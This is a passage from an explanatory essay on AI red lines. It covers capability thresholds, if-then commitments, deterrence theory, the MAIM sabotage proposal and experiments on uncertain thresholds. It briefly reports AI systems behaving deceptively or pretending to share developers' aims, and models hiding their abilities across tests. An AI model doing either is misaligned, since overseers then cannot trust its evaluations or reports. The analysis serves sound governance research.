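|---|---|---|
| Line, if D is certain | 20 hours (3 doublings) | 2.5 hours (6 doublings) |
| Line, with a safety factor of 4 | 5 hours (5 doublings) | 38 minutes (8 doublings) |

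In the last case, people would have to respond to a system that can do 38 minutes of work because they feared a later system that could do a month of work. Many would find that absurd at the time. Researchers can estimate doubling times for some skills, but nobody has measured D, and L depends mostly on politics.

The model also assumes a steady pace. Suppose AI systems speed up AI research, and the doubling time falls from four months to two just as a system crosses the 20-hour line. The three remaining doublings will then take six months instead of 12, and the response will come six months too late. Capability also rises in steps, since developers can fully test an AI model only after training it. If each new AI model is four times as capable as the last, one could overshoot the line by nearly two doublings before anyone notices.

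A quicker response allows a smaller margin. Suppose detection takes two of the 12 months, the decision six and the action four. If governments cut the decision to one month by agreeing on the response beforehand, the total falls to seven months. The line can then be set at about 48 hours instead of 20 if capability doubles every four months, or 14 hours instead of 2.5 if it doubles every two. Agreeing in advance therefore lets people keep more of AI's benefits.

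Slower progress would help too. Kokotajlo has since set out "AI 2040: Plan A", a policy for delaying superintelligence, in an interview with Lawfare. Ord doubted in 2020 that slowing technology was practical. He told the Future of Life Institute that if one country held back, others might move ahead, and that the few people then worried about such risks would waste their energy arguing against progress.

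### Turning a line into a trigger

An if-then commitment settles in advance how to respond when an AI model reaches a capability threshold. A developer promises, or the law requires, that release or further development will wait if the safeguards aren't ready by then. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and explained it in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), calls the capability itself the tripwire.

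In his main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to guide someone through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and the model's help gives them a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. A developer with such a model must ensure that even determined users can't get this help from it, and must secure its weights so that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. Until the developer can do both, it should not release or keep the model.

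This is weaker than a strict red line, but the two have the same effect while no adequate safeguard exists.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) reserves tripwires for threats that have a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion, and whose safeguards are hard to prepare. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents. His six candidates cover weapons advice to amateurs, weapons development by states, hacking by states, the discovery of software flaws, mass persuasion and the automation of AI research.

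Nobody can test the weapons tripwire directly, since that would mean letting amateurs build weapons. A cheap substitute is to ask the model questions about biology. If it does worse than a person working without AI, it probably can't replace an expert adviser. In a much more expensive test, amateurs use the model in a laboratory to complete harmless tasks about as difficult as making a weapon. Karnofsky calls the hardest test that is practical to run a "limit eval". A model that passes might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test could then show this, so he thinks people should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

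The cheaper tests are easier than the real task, so developers can use them to leave what the Carnegie Endowment paper calls a buffer. With this buffer, safeguards are required once tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

Raman and colleagues want a margin of this kind in every threshold. Anthropic had defined its limit on help with weapons in terms of human expertise, and Raman and colleagues suggest a limit halfway to expert level, especially for models that a developer plans to publish. If "halfway" means half the capability, the margin is only one doubling, which takes four months at the slower pace in the illustration and two at the faster one. A company might add a filter in that time, but governments could hardly negotiate a treaty.

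Raman and colleagues also explain how to allow for measurement error. Suppose the limit is a 30-point rise in amateurs' success rate, and a study finds a rise of 20 points, with a plausible range of 5 to 35. Because the top of that range is above the limit, they would treat the result as a reason to run a larger study before calling the model safe.

A trigger can lead to anything from a closer look to a complete halt. Cheap responses suit early, uncertain signs, and costly ones need better evidence. Combining these proposals gives a scale like this:

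| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A model scores well on a cheap test | Experts test it in depth |
| The experts can't rule out that a dangerous capability is near | Outside reviewers check the results, and the developer tightens security |
| A model makes hackers much more effective | The developer delays wide release while testers compare the gains to attackers and defenders |
| A model passes a limit eval for weapons advice | The developer stops release and further development until its safeguards work |
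| A model can do the work of a leading AI research team | Development halts unless there is government oversight, security against foreign spies and a plan for detecting rogue systems |

Waiting for good evidence can defeat the purpose of the last trigger. OpenAI's safety policy lists two signs that AI has begun to improve itself. The early sign is an AI agent with superhuman research ability, and the late sign is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, AI will have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before anyone can confirm the late sign.

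### If there is no sharp point

Kokotajlo accepts that people might lose their influence over the future gradually, over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. In climate policy, The MIT Press Reader's *Don't Let Climate Fatalism Become a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* rejects the idea that action becomes useless after a point of no return, because every tenth of a degree of warming makes a difference. This argument is compatible with Lenton's example, since a smooth rise in temperature can still push a particular ice sheet past its tipping point.

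Gradual change can also be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. It describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. If a response took 12 months, a third of that period would pass before it had any effect. A red line drawn during such rapid progress would be partly arbitrary, but it could still be useful, as speed limits are.

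The objection is more serious for tripwires than for red lines in general. The Carnegie Endowment paper concedes that if-then commitments work best against a small number of distinct catastrophes. Where harm builds up through many small incidents, it may be better to watch for it and react. Two of Kokotajlo's three examples are gradual in this way, and no test of a single model would reveal that a country had become too dependent on AI to slow down. *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, recommends also setting warning levels for society-wide indicators, including job losses, lawsuits, fake content and cyberattacks.

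### Signs that miss the danger

Economic growth, which economists and forecasters often use to judge how far AI has come, may also be the wrong thing to watch. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the point of no return could come years before growth speeds up. Businesses need time to turn a new ability into products and factories, but a single AI system that is too expensive for ordinary work might gain political influence much sooner.

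Kokotajlo draws a comparison with the European empires. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't really begin to accelerate until around 1850. Someone watching output for signs of European dominance would have been about 150 years late. He accepts that with AI, output could accelerate first.

A test may underestimate an AI model's abilities because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools, or overestimate them because the model has memorised similar problems.

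Using several signs reduces the chance of missing a danger but can increase false alarms. Suppose three signs each miss a real danger 30 percent of the time and give a false alarm 10 percent of the time, independently of one another.

- If one sign is enough to trigger a response, people miss the danger about 3 percent of the time and get a false alarm 27 percent of the time.
- If the response requires two signs, they miss the danger 22 percent of the time and get a false alarm 3 percent of the time.

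One sign could therefore be enough for an outside review, while a halt might require two. But real signs are unlikely to be independent. A model that hides its abilities in one test may hide them in all three, which would make the chance of a miss higher than the figures given here.

### Lines drawn too early

In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it feared misuse. The organiser who warned that the point of no return might pass unnoticed also cites this case as a reason for care. Caution was reasonable given what people knew at the time, but a ban on models at the level of GPT-3, the next version, would probably have been an error. It would have held back useful products and much of the research from which people learned to make later models safer, and it would have made people less likely to believe the next warning.

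Each extra doubling of safety margin costs less when progress is faster, even though faster progress makes an early line look more extreme. In the earlier model, each extra doubling brings a halt forward by T months, the time capability takes to double. Suppose that a month's delay costs $10 billion, and that one extra doubling lowers the chance of passing the point of no return by one percentage point. If capability doubles every four months, the extra margin costs $40 billion and is worth having if the catastrophe would cost more than $4 trillion. If it doubles every two months, the figures are $20 billion and $2 trillion. For comparison, the Carnegie paper cites an estimate that Covid-19 had cut economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024.

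Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, later revised his view of how a line would work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he calls it a mistake to have imagined a single "risk line". Such a line would have to come early enough to stop companies from imposing serious risks but late enough for a warning to persuade governments.

Karnofsky's example is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to turn on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this state, in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high, a grey zone, and expects it to last a long time. He thinks that if one company stopped work in the grey zone, most people would conclude it was raising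 a false alarm. He also felt enormous pressure inside Anthropic to judge that its models had not crossed the next line, because crossing it would have required a damaging pause.

Karnofsky's employer benefits from this conclusion, but the grey zone is a real problem for early lines, because they are drawn before the evidence is clear. A rule for all developers would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone, but it would not convince a sceptical public that anyone needed to stop, and a law that halts a popular technology needs public support to last.

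Other critics think if-then commitments come too late. A commenter on *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that companies act on the triggers a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as AI that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. AI systems have since done these things or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause.

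Old triggers that AI has since met illustrate how people can stop finding a behaviour alarming once it has become familiar, which is partly why proponents want lines in writing. But such triggers are easy to choose in hindsight, and people in 2020 might simply have drawn their lines too early, as with GPT-2.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Society can easily change a new technology but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Kokotajlo's example of AI systems that earn too much money for anyone to slow them down is an extreme case of this later stage.

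AI developers also know the difficulties of the first stage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company defined its early safety levels in detail but deliberately left the later ones open, because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify.

Karnofsky argued in 2024 that waiting for better knowledge has its own dangers. Companies were building more powerful systems without waiting for a consensus on the risks, so he thought they shouldn't wait for one before committing to safeguards. Researching every part of such a commitment thoroughly could take years, and by then harm might be harder or even impossible to prevent. Raman and colleagues similarly ask for thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

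An if-then commitment eases the dilemma by letting people choose the response early, while they can still impose it, and carry it out only if later evidence calls for it. It can also appeal to people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive, because those who doubt it will arrive soon, or at all, expect the commitment to require little of them beyond the testing.

The commitment still has to hold until the evidence arrives. By then, companies may be earning a lot of money from systems just below the line, which gives them a strong reason to argue that it is in the wrong place. Sometimes they will be right, as a developer objecting to a GPT-3 ban would have been. Collingridge favoured decisions that people could easily correct, but a developer that can easily correct its own red line can also easily abandon it. A compromise would be to allow changes only at fixed review dates,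 and only with the approval of experts who don't work for the developer.

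## What a red line tells adversaries and allies

If a developer can drop its red line at any time, others have little reason to rely on it. Governments face the same problem with one another, which strategists have studied since the early Cold War. A government's red line can be a promise ("we will not do this"), which reassures a rival, or a threat ("we will respond if you do this"), which deters one. The United States and China each made a promise in 2024 when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An example of a threat would be a government warning that it will sabotage any foreign data centre where AI systems improve themselves unsupervised.

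Others may doubt that a country will keep a promise it could gain by breaking, or carry out a threat if doing so could harm the country itself too much. A threat also has to include a promise not to attack a country that stops at the line, because a country that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to stop there.

### Giving up the freedom to back down

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains commitment with the sale of a house. A buyer wants to pay $16,000 but would pay up to $20,000. The seller knows this, so the buyer can't convincingly call $16,000 a final offer. The buyer then makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that they won't pay more than $16,000. Paying even $17,000 would now leave the buyer $2,000 worse off than not buying. Once the seller sees the bet, it makes sense to accept $16,000.

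The buyer gains by giving up a choice, but only because the seller can see that the buyer has given it up. Governments can rarely make such bets, so they mostly stake their reputations. This works only if others know what a government committed to and can find out whether it complied. A red line therefore does little if it is secret or if nobody can observe whether it has been crossed.

Schelling thought a threat should apply to visible acts instead of intentions, even if the acts do no harm in themselves. For example, the threat might be to punish people for carrying weapons, not just for using them. He also wanted to leave as little room for judgment as possible, because once a threat has failed to deter, both sides would welcome an excuse not to carry it out. By this standard, a threat against "seeking AI dominance" is weak, much weaker than one against running more than a stated number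 of AI chips without inspectors.

Schelling's later work on focal points helps explain where a line should go. People who have to coordinate without a full agreement tend to settle on an option that stands out. Two armies may both stop at a river because each expects the other to stop there. "No poison gas" can hold as a limit in wartime, but "only a little gas" probably can't, since nothing separates one small amount from the next. A complete ban on unsupervised self-improvement has the same advantage over a rule that lets AI systems do up to 60 percent of the research, because governments would have no particular reason to settle on 60 instead of 70. But the ban stands out only if governments agree on what "unsupervised" means.

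### Costs that make words believable

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal, a statement or act that others believe because it would be too costly for someone who didn't mean it. A leader can tie hands by creating a cost that applies only if the leader breaks the commitment. The usual example is an audience cost, the penalty that voters or foreign governments impose on a leader who goes back on a public statement. Researchers have also studied audience costs in survey experiments. A leader can instead sink costs by incurring them immediately, for instance by mobilising troops. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds instalment costs and reducible costs.

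| Kind of cost | When the country pays | Possible example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its word | A president publicly rules out AI control of nuclear launches |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A government fits monitoring equipment in its own data centres |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | It pays the yearly running costs of a foreign inspectors' office |
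| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets some back by keeping its word | It leaves a deposit abroad that it recovers after ten years of compliance |

In Fearon's game-theoretic model, leaders never bluff, whether they tie their hands or sink costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, but at a greater risk of war, since a leader who would lose too much by backing down will fight if challenged. Fearon acknowledges that the model's reasoning against bluffing doesn't seem to hold in every real case. In Quek's experiments, each of the four kinds of cost could make a signal more credible when it was high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

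### When a promise is informative

A simple model explains why inspections matter so much. Imagine a country that promises not to let AI systems improve themselves unsupervised but secretly intends to do it. If others believe the promise, the country gains B, perhaps because they slow their own programmes or sell it more chips. If they catch it, it pays A in sanctions and lost trust. They catch it with probability p. The false promise is a bad deal for the country only if

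pA > B

Let B be 4 and A be 6.

- If p is 0.5, the expected penalty is 3, so a dishonest country gains 1 on average by making the promise. Honest and dishonest countries will both make it, and others learn nothing from hearing it.
- If inspections raise p to 0.8, the expected penalty is 4.8, so a dishonest country loses 0.8 on average. Only honest countries will make the promise.

A rival that initially gave the country an even chance of being honest would still do so at p = 0.5. The same words would convince it once p passed two thirds, for example at p = 0.8.

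A harsher penalty could have the same effect. With p still at 0.5, any penalty A above 8 would deter a dishonest country from signing. But if inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country 10 percent of the time, it loses an average of 0.6 when the penalty is 6 and an average of 5 when the penalty is 50. A loss of 5 is more than the 4 it gains from being believed, so even honest countries would refuse to sign. Better detection is usually a safer way to make promises credible than harsher punishment.

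The model also assumes that crossing the line doesn't make the penalty less harmful to the country. If its new AI systems made it so rich that sanctions hurt it less, and A fell to 4.5, the expected penalty at p = 0.8 would be 3.6 and the country would again gain from making a false promise.

### What allies can rely on and what they must match

Allies pay attention to red lines too. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, begins by observing that some French people doubted American troops would defend France, though nobody doubted they would defend California. Schelling wrote of American promises to fight for other countries, "Saying so, unfortunately, does not make it true."

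An ally would want to know whether the country that drew an AI red line would enforce it. If the United States credibly threatened to stop any foreign project that let AI improve itself unsupervised, Japan might decide that it didn't need its own means of stopping such a project. If Japan doubted the threat, it might develop those means or start a rival AI project.

An ally also learns what supporting the line could involve. An American ban on unsupervised AI self-improvement would achieve little if developers could move their experiments to a data centre in an allied country, so the ally would need a similar ban. It might also have to join sanctions against a country that crossed the line, or face retaliation for sabotage launched from its territory.

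A treaty could settle some of this in advance. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies Fearon's distinction to treaties, which can work as commitments or as costly signals. Allies currently do much less. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a Center for a New American Security study of Chinese AI, describes allied coordination on the subject as "limited and ad hoc" and recommends monthly meetings between the United States and a core group of allies.

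### Threatening to disable a rival's project

The best-known plan for deterrence over AI is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

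Hendrycks and colleagues argue that countries would want to stop a rival that came close to superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and develop weapons that left other countries at its mercy. They also think other countries could stop the project. Large data centres are easy to find and impossible to defend against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still get in. A government that expects its project to be stopped has less reason to start it.

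The threatened response would escalate in steps:

1. Spies read the developer's messages and break into its staff's devices.
2. Saboteurs secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike those sites, which the proposal considers probably unnecessary.
5. The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

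Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists but governments must keep it stable. Governments should explain the steps to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They should build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each remained vulnerable. Inspectors should be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site complies, which would protect its secrets.

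The proposal rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want many of the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of secret work if nobody could check. In the simple model, B is large and p is small.

Under MAIM, a country sabotages a dangerous AI project before it causes a disaster, while the country can still protect itself. This makes the threat easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, which an enemy may doubt because firing missiles after a nuclear attack can no longer save the country's cities.

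### Would the threat work?

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. Most concern whether the line is clear, whether others can see when it is crossed, and whether the threat is credible. MIRI, which wants to prevent superintelligence altogether, agrees that states won't stand by while a rival builds it, but doubts that MAIM would be stable.

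**Clarity.** *Superintelligence Strategy* aims its threat at "destabilizing AI projects" without defining them precisely. Hendrycks later gave the example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. Like the Athens participants, MIRI sees no natural cut-off as AI gradually takes over research. Training a model to program well is also likely to make it better at AI research, whether or not its developers intend that.

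Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the line is clear enough. They argue that sabotage is plainly warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems is designing the next generation with no people involved, and that even allies would have reason to object, since a loss of control would threaten them too. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives the similar example of Russia, which can't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets but would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

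The power grid example is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Both examples suggest that a vague threat can deter an extreme act, but MIRI worries about gradual progress towards one.

**Visibility.** Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be, and a finished model can improve a lot when someone gives it better tools. Foreign spies know even less. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a country can't credibly threaten to punish a red-line crossing it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see one.

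Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts put months to years between the start of fully automated research and superintelligence, long enough to intervene. They cite a critic, David Abecassis, who thinks the gap could be only days or weeks. They answer that in that case, inspections would let countries enforce an earlier line.

MIRI suggests starting with the earlier red line by controlling the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe much more easily than a change in how a laboratory does its research. This follows Schelling's advice to punish carrying weapons instead of using them. MIRI accepts the drawback that these controls would delay other benefits of advanced AI, because the same chips also run harmless services.

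**Credibility.** MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch training closely, so they would often notice the damage and restart from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In role-playing exercises about an AI race, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other and continued development more slowly. The essay reports no exercise in which even missile strikes halted AI development. The sample is small, and players' guesses about sabotage are not evidence of how well it would work. Still, the threat of delay may not deter a government that expects the winner of the race to dominate the world. Stronger deterrence would then require threats against targets outside AI, which would increase the risk of war.

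Hendrycks and Khoja think a delay is still worthwhile. A country that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research. If it fortifies its data centres and refuses to negotiate, it also reveals its intentions. Here they are defending MAIM as a way to slow a rival, a more modest aim than deterring it.

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three steps and estimates the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

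| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. The result depends heavily on the guesses, since 80 percent for each step would give 51 percent and 50 percent for each would give 12.5 percent. Delaney thinks China might hold back because it feared escalation or expected to catch up quickly by copying American models. The United States might mistake a real threat for a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action.

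Delaney and the defenders of MAIM suggest that mild attacks could show where the line is before anyone resorts to severe ones. This conflicts with keeping the attacks secret. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends some forms of sabotage partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, which would hide the cause. But a developer that blames a software fault learns nothing about a red line. An attack works as a warning only if the victim recognises it as sabotage, which also makes retaliation more likely.

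### Calming a rival's fears

A country leading in AI could also try to reassure its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could commit itself never to "trample" other countries, meaning to use AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to do so easily. This red line would restrict only how the United States uses AI, so it could still build powerful systems.

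Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. The United States would make it now but have to keep it after becoming far more powerful, when today's penalties might seem trivial. Its intentions might also change, because new leaders come to power and the prospect of dominance can change what current leaders want.

Patell and Guest model the problem as a game. The United States, which may be restrained or aggressive, promises not to use overwhelming power against its rival and stakes something worth m on that promise. The rival then decides whether to attack before the United States gains that power. If it doesn't attack, the United States gains the power and decides whether to use it. A restrained government has nothing to gain from using it, but an aggressive one would gain V, so an aggressive government keeps the promise only if m is at least V.

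Suppose an aggressive government gains V by breaking its promise and incurs a penalty of m. If V is 100 and m is 20, the government will make the promise, avoid a war and then break its word for a net gain of 80. If m is 100 or more, it has no reason to break its word, so its rival can rely on the promise without knowing the government's intentions. The rival can't infer those intentions from the promise, because aggressive and non-aggressive governments both make it.

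Sunk and instalment costs don't help in this game, because an aggressive government gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war and would accept them too. Reducible costs are more promising, and they resemble some very old customs. Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled that ancient enemies exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass. A modern hostage could be computing power. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The arrangement would fail if the United States could take the chips back by force or no longer needed them.

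Patell and Guest also consider steps that need no new technology. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. The government could arrange for model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave, to include respect for other countries' sovereignty. They think each measure would probably be too weak alone, but several together might reassure a rival. Checking the technical measures would be hard, because a rival would need to know both that the AI systems it could see would refuse to help with an attack and that there were no secret ones.

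The task is easier if the rival is unsure what will happen. Suppose the rival would lose 10 in an early war and 100 if it were trampled. It would then attack if it thought the chance of being trampled was above 10 percent. If it sees a 50 percent chance that the United States will gain overwhelming power, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then abuse it, the chance of being trampled is 20 percent, and the rival attacks. Measures that cut the 40 percent to 15 would lower the chance of being trampled to 7.5 percent and prevent the war, although the rival would still be far from trusting the United States.

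The fear may be exaggerated. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender could use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably, and the attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions. If governments accepted this, they would have less reason to sabotage a rival or demand reassurance from it. But Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same volume, points out that their decisions will depend on what they believe about AI, true or not.

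Mueller also warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals judge a country more by its actions than its words. A government that promised restraint while racing to build superintelligence would probably not convince them. It would also have to choose between protecting its data centres, which discourages an attack, and leaving them exposed, which shows rivals they could still stop it.

### Staying just short of the line

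A clear red line also shows a rival how far it can safely go. Mueller notes that an opponent may approach an explicit line without crossing it, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept the opponent further away. If governments banned training runs above a certain size, some developers would plan runs just below the limit.

A rival can also cross the line in steps too small to justify a response. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) finds that this approach is more attractive when retaliation would be damaging and the other side is unlikely to undo what has happened. The term dates to at least the 1940s, when the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have cut away his opponents "like slices of salami" (Maass, 2021).

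Such tactics suit AI research, where control can be handed over in small steps. A laboratory might let AI systems write code, then choose experiments, then run them overnight, and finally have people approve the work only by skimming a weekly summary. Few governments would bomb a data centre over any one of these changes, and none can erase what a laboratory has already learned.

Schelling's remedy was to divide the threat into small steps as well. Someone who wants to stop a man from kicking a dog should threaten a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. A government could suspend some chip sales each time a laboratory refused an inspection or removed a human check. It would be more willing to impose these penalties than to launch a missile strike, and imposing the early ones would make its later threats more believable.

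An empty threat can be worse than none. Nations bluff, as Schelling noted in *The Art of Commitment*, but they also make sincere threats and then change their minds when it is time to act. The usual modern example is Barack Obama's decision not to bomb Syria after it crossed his red line on chemical weapons. Mueller finds many other examples among American and Russian leaders in the past decade. If a government doesn't respond when one AI red line is crossed, rivals have a reason to test the next, so it should threaten only what it expects to carry out.

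Leaders often prefer to be vague for this reason. The United States, for example, is deliberately ambiguous about whether it would fight to defend Taiwan. Ambiguity can also keep a rival further from the line. Suppose a rival gains 1 for every unit of AI capability it reaches but loses everything if it crosses the line. If it knows the line is at 100, it will go to 99. If it knows only that the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100, going to 60 means a 20 percent chance of losing everything. The expected gain is then 48, which is less than the 50 it is sure to get by stopping at 50.

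The advantage disappears if the rival doubts that anyone would respond at 60, and Schelling's objection to leaving room for judgment then applies again. Vagueness weakens a threat when the country making it would prefer not to carry it out, because the vagueness gives that country an excuse not to act. It does less harm when responding would clearly be in the country's interest, as it might be if a rival were about to lose control of a superintelligent system.

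Vagueness helps a promise of restraint much less. Inspectors can't check compliance with an undefined line, and a fearful rival will assume that the promise doesn't cover what the rival fears most.

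## Experiments on groups that face a dangerous threshold

A government can choose to draw a vague red line, but perhaps nobody knows where the point of no return is. Researchers have used games with real money to study how this uncertainty affects cooperation. They designed the games with climate change in mind, so each player represents a country that must decide how much to pay to help the group avoid disaster.

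### Paying to avoid a shared loss

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) introduced the basic game in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds they put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to one another. If the account reached €120 by the end, everyone kept whatever money they had left. If the account fell short, they risked losing all of that money. The researchers tried three levels of risk, with ten groups at each.

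| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Groups that reached €120 | Earnings if everyone pays €20 | Average earnings if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

At the two lower levels of risk, a group had nothing to gain on average by paying, and unsurprisingly almost all of them failed. At 90 percent risk, players who cooperated could expect five times as much as players in a group that paid nothing, but each player would still prefer the others to pay, and half the groups missed the target.

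*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later version of the experiment in which players could announce how much they meant to give. Although these announcements weren't binding, they made groups much more likely to succeed.

In all these games, the players knew exactly how much they had to raise.

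### Hiding the threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, changed that. They put 400 students in Germany in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend and could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at 10 cents and ten at €1. Each player received 5 cents for every chip the group bought. If the group bought too few, each player lost €15, which came partly out of a separate €20 that they couldn't spend. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

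The game had four versions, each played by ten groups. In two versions, players knew that the group needed 150 chips. In the other two, they knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computerised wheel picked the number after everyone had contributed. The versions also differed in whether players knew the size of the loss.

| Threshold | Loss per player | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
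|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Of the 20 groups with a hidden threshold, 16 bought so few chips that they were certain to lose. The other four had at least an 80 percent chance of losing, and all four lost.

Players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than the others and then bought about half as many chips. In a questionnaire, they said they had used their proposals to encourage others to pay, which helps explain the difference.

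Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since governments might be able to cooperate without agreeing on how bad a loss of control would be. But even the smallest loss in the game, €10, was well worth avoiding, whereas some people in the AI debate think the loss would be close to zero. The experiment did not include anyone with that belief.

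### Why cooperation collapses

Suppose the threshold is 150 and all ten players plan to buy 15 chips each. A player who skips buying one of the €1 chips saves 95 cents (the price minus the 5 cents the chip would have returned) but loses €15, so nobody who trusts the others would do it. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each player wants to do their part as long as everyone else does.

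Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and all ten players plan to buy 20 chips each, which would make the group safe. A player who holds back one chip still saves 95 cents, but the chance of disaster rises by only one percentage point, which costs that player 15 cents on average. Every player therefore has a reason to hold back, even though each missing chip costs the ten players €2 between them and saves only €1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race between two labs described earlier.

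The same reasoning gives the point at which one game turns into the other. Let X be the loss, W the width of the range in which the threshold might lie, c the price of an expensive chip and b what it pays back to its buyer. If everyone else does their part, a player has no reason to hold back as long as

X / W ≥ c − b

With a loss of €15 and a saving of 95 cents, cooperation can last only if W is no more than 15.8 chips.

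*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared ranges on both sides of that value. The average threshold was always 150, and each range again had ten groups of ten.

| Possible thresholds | Width | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
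| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
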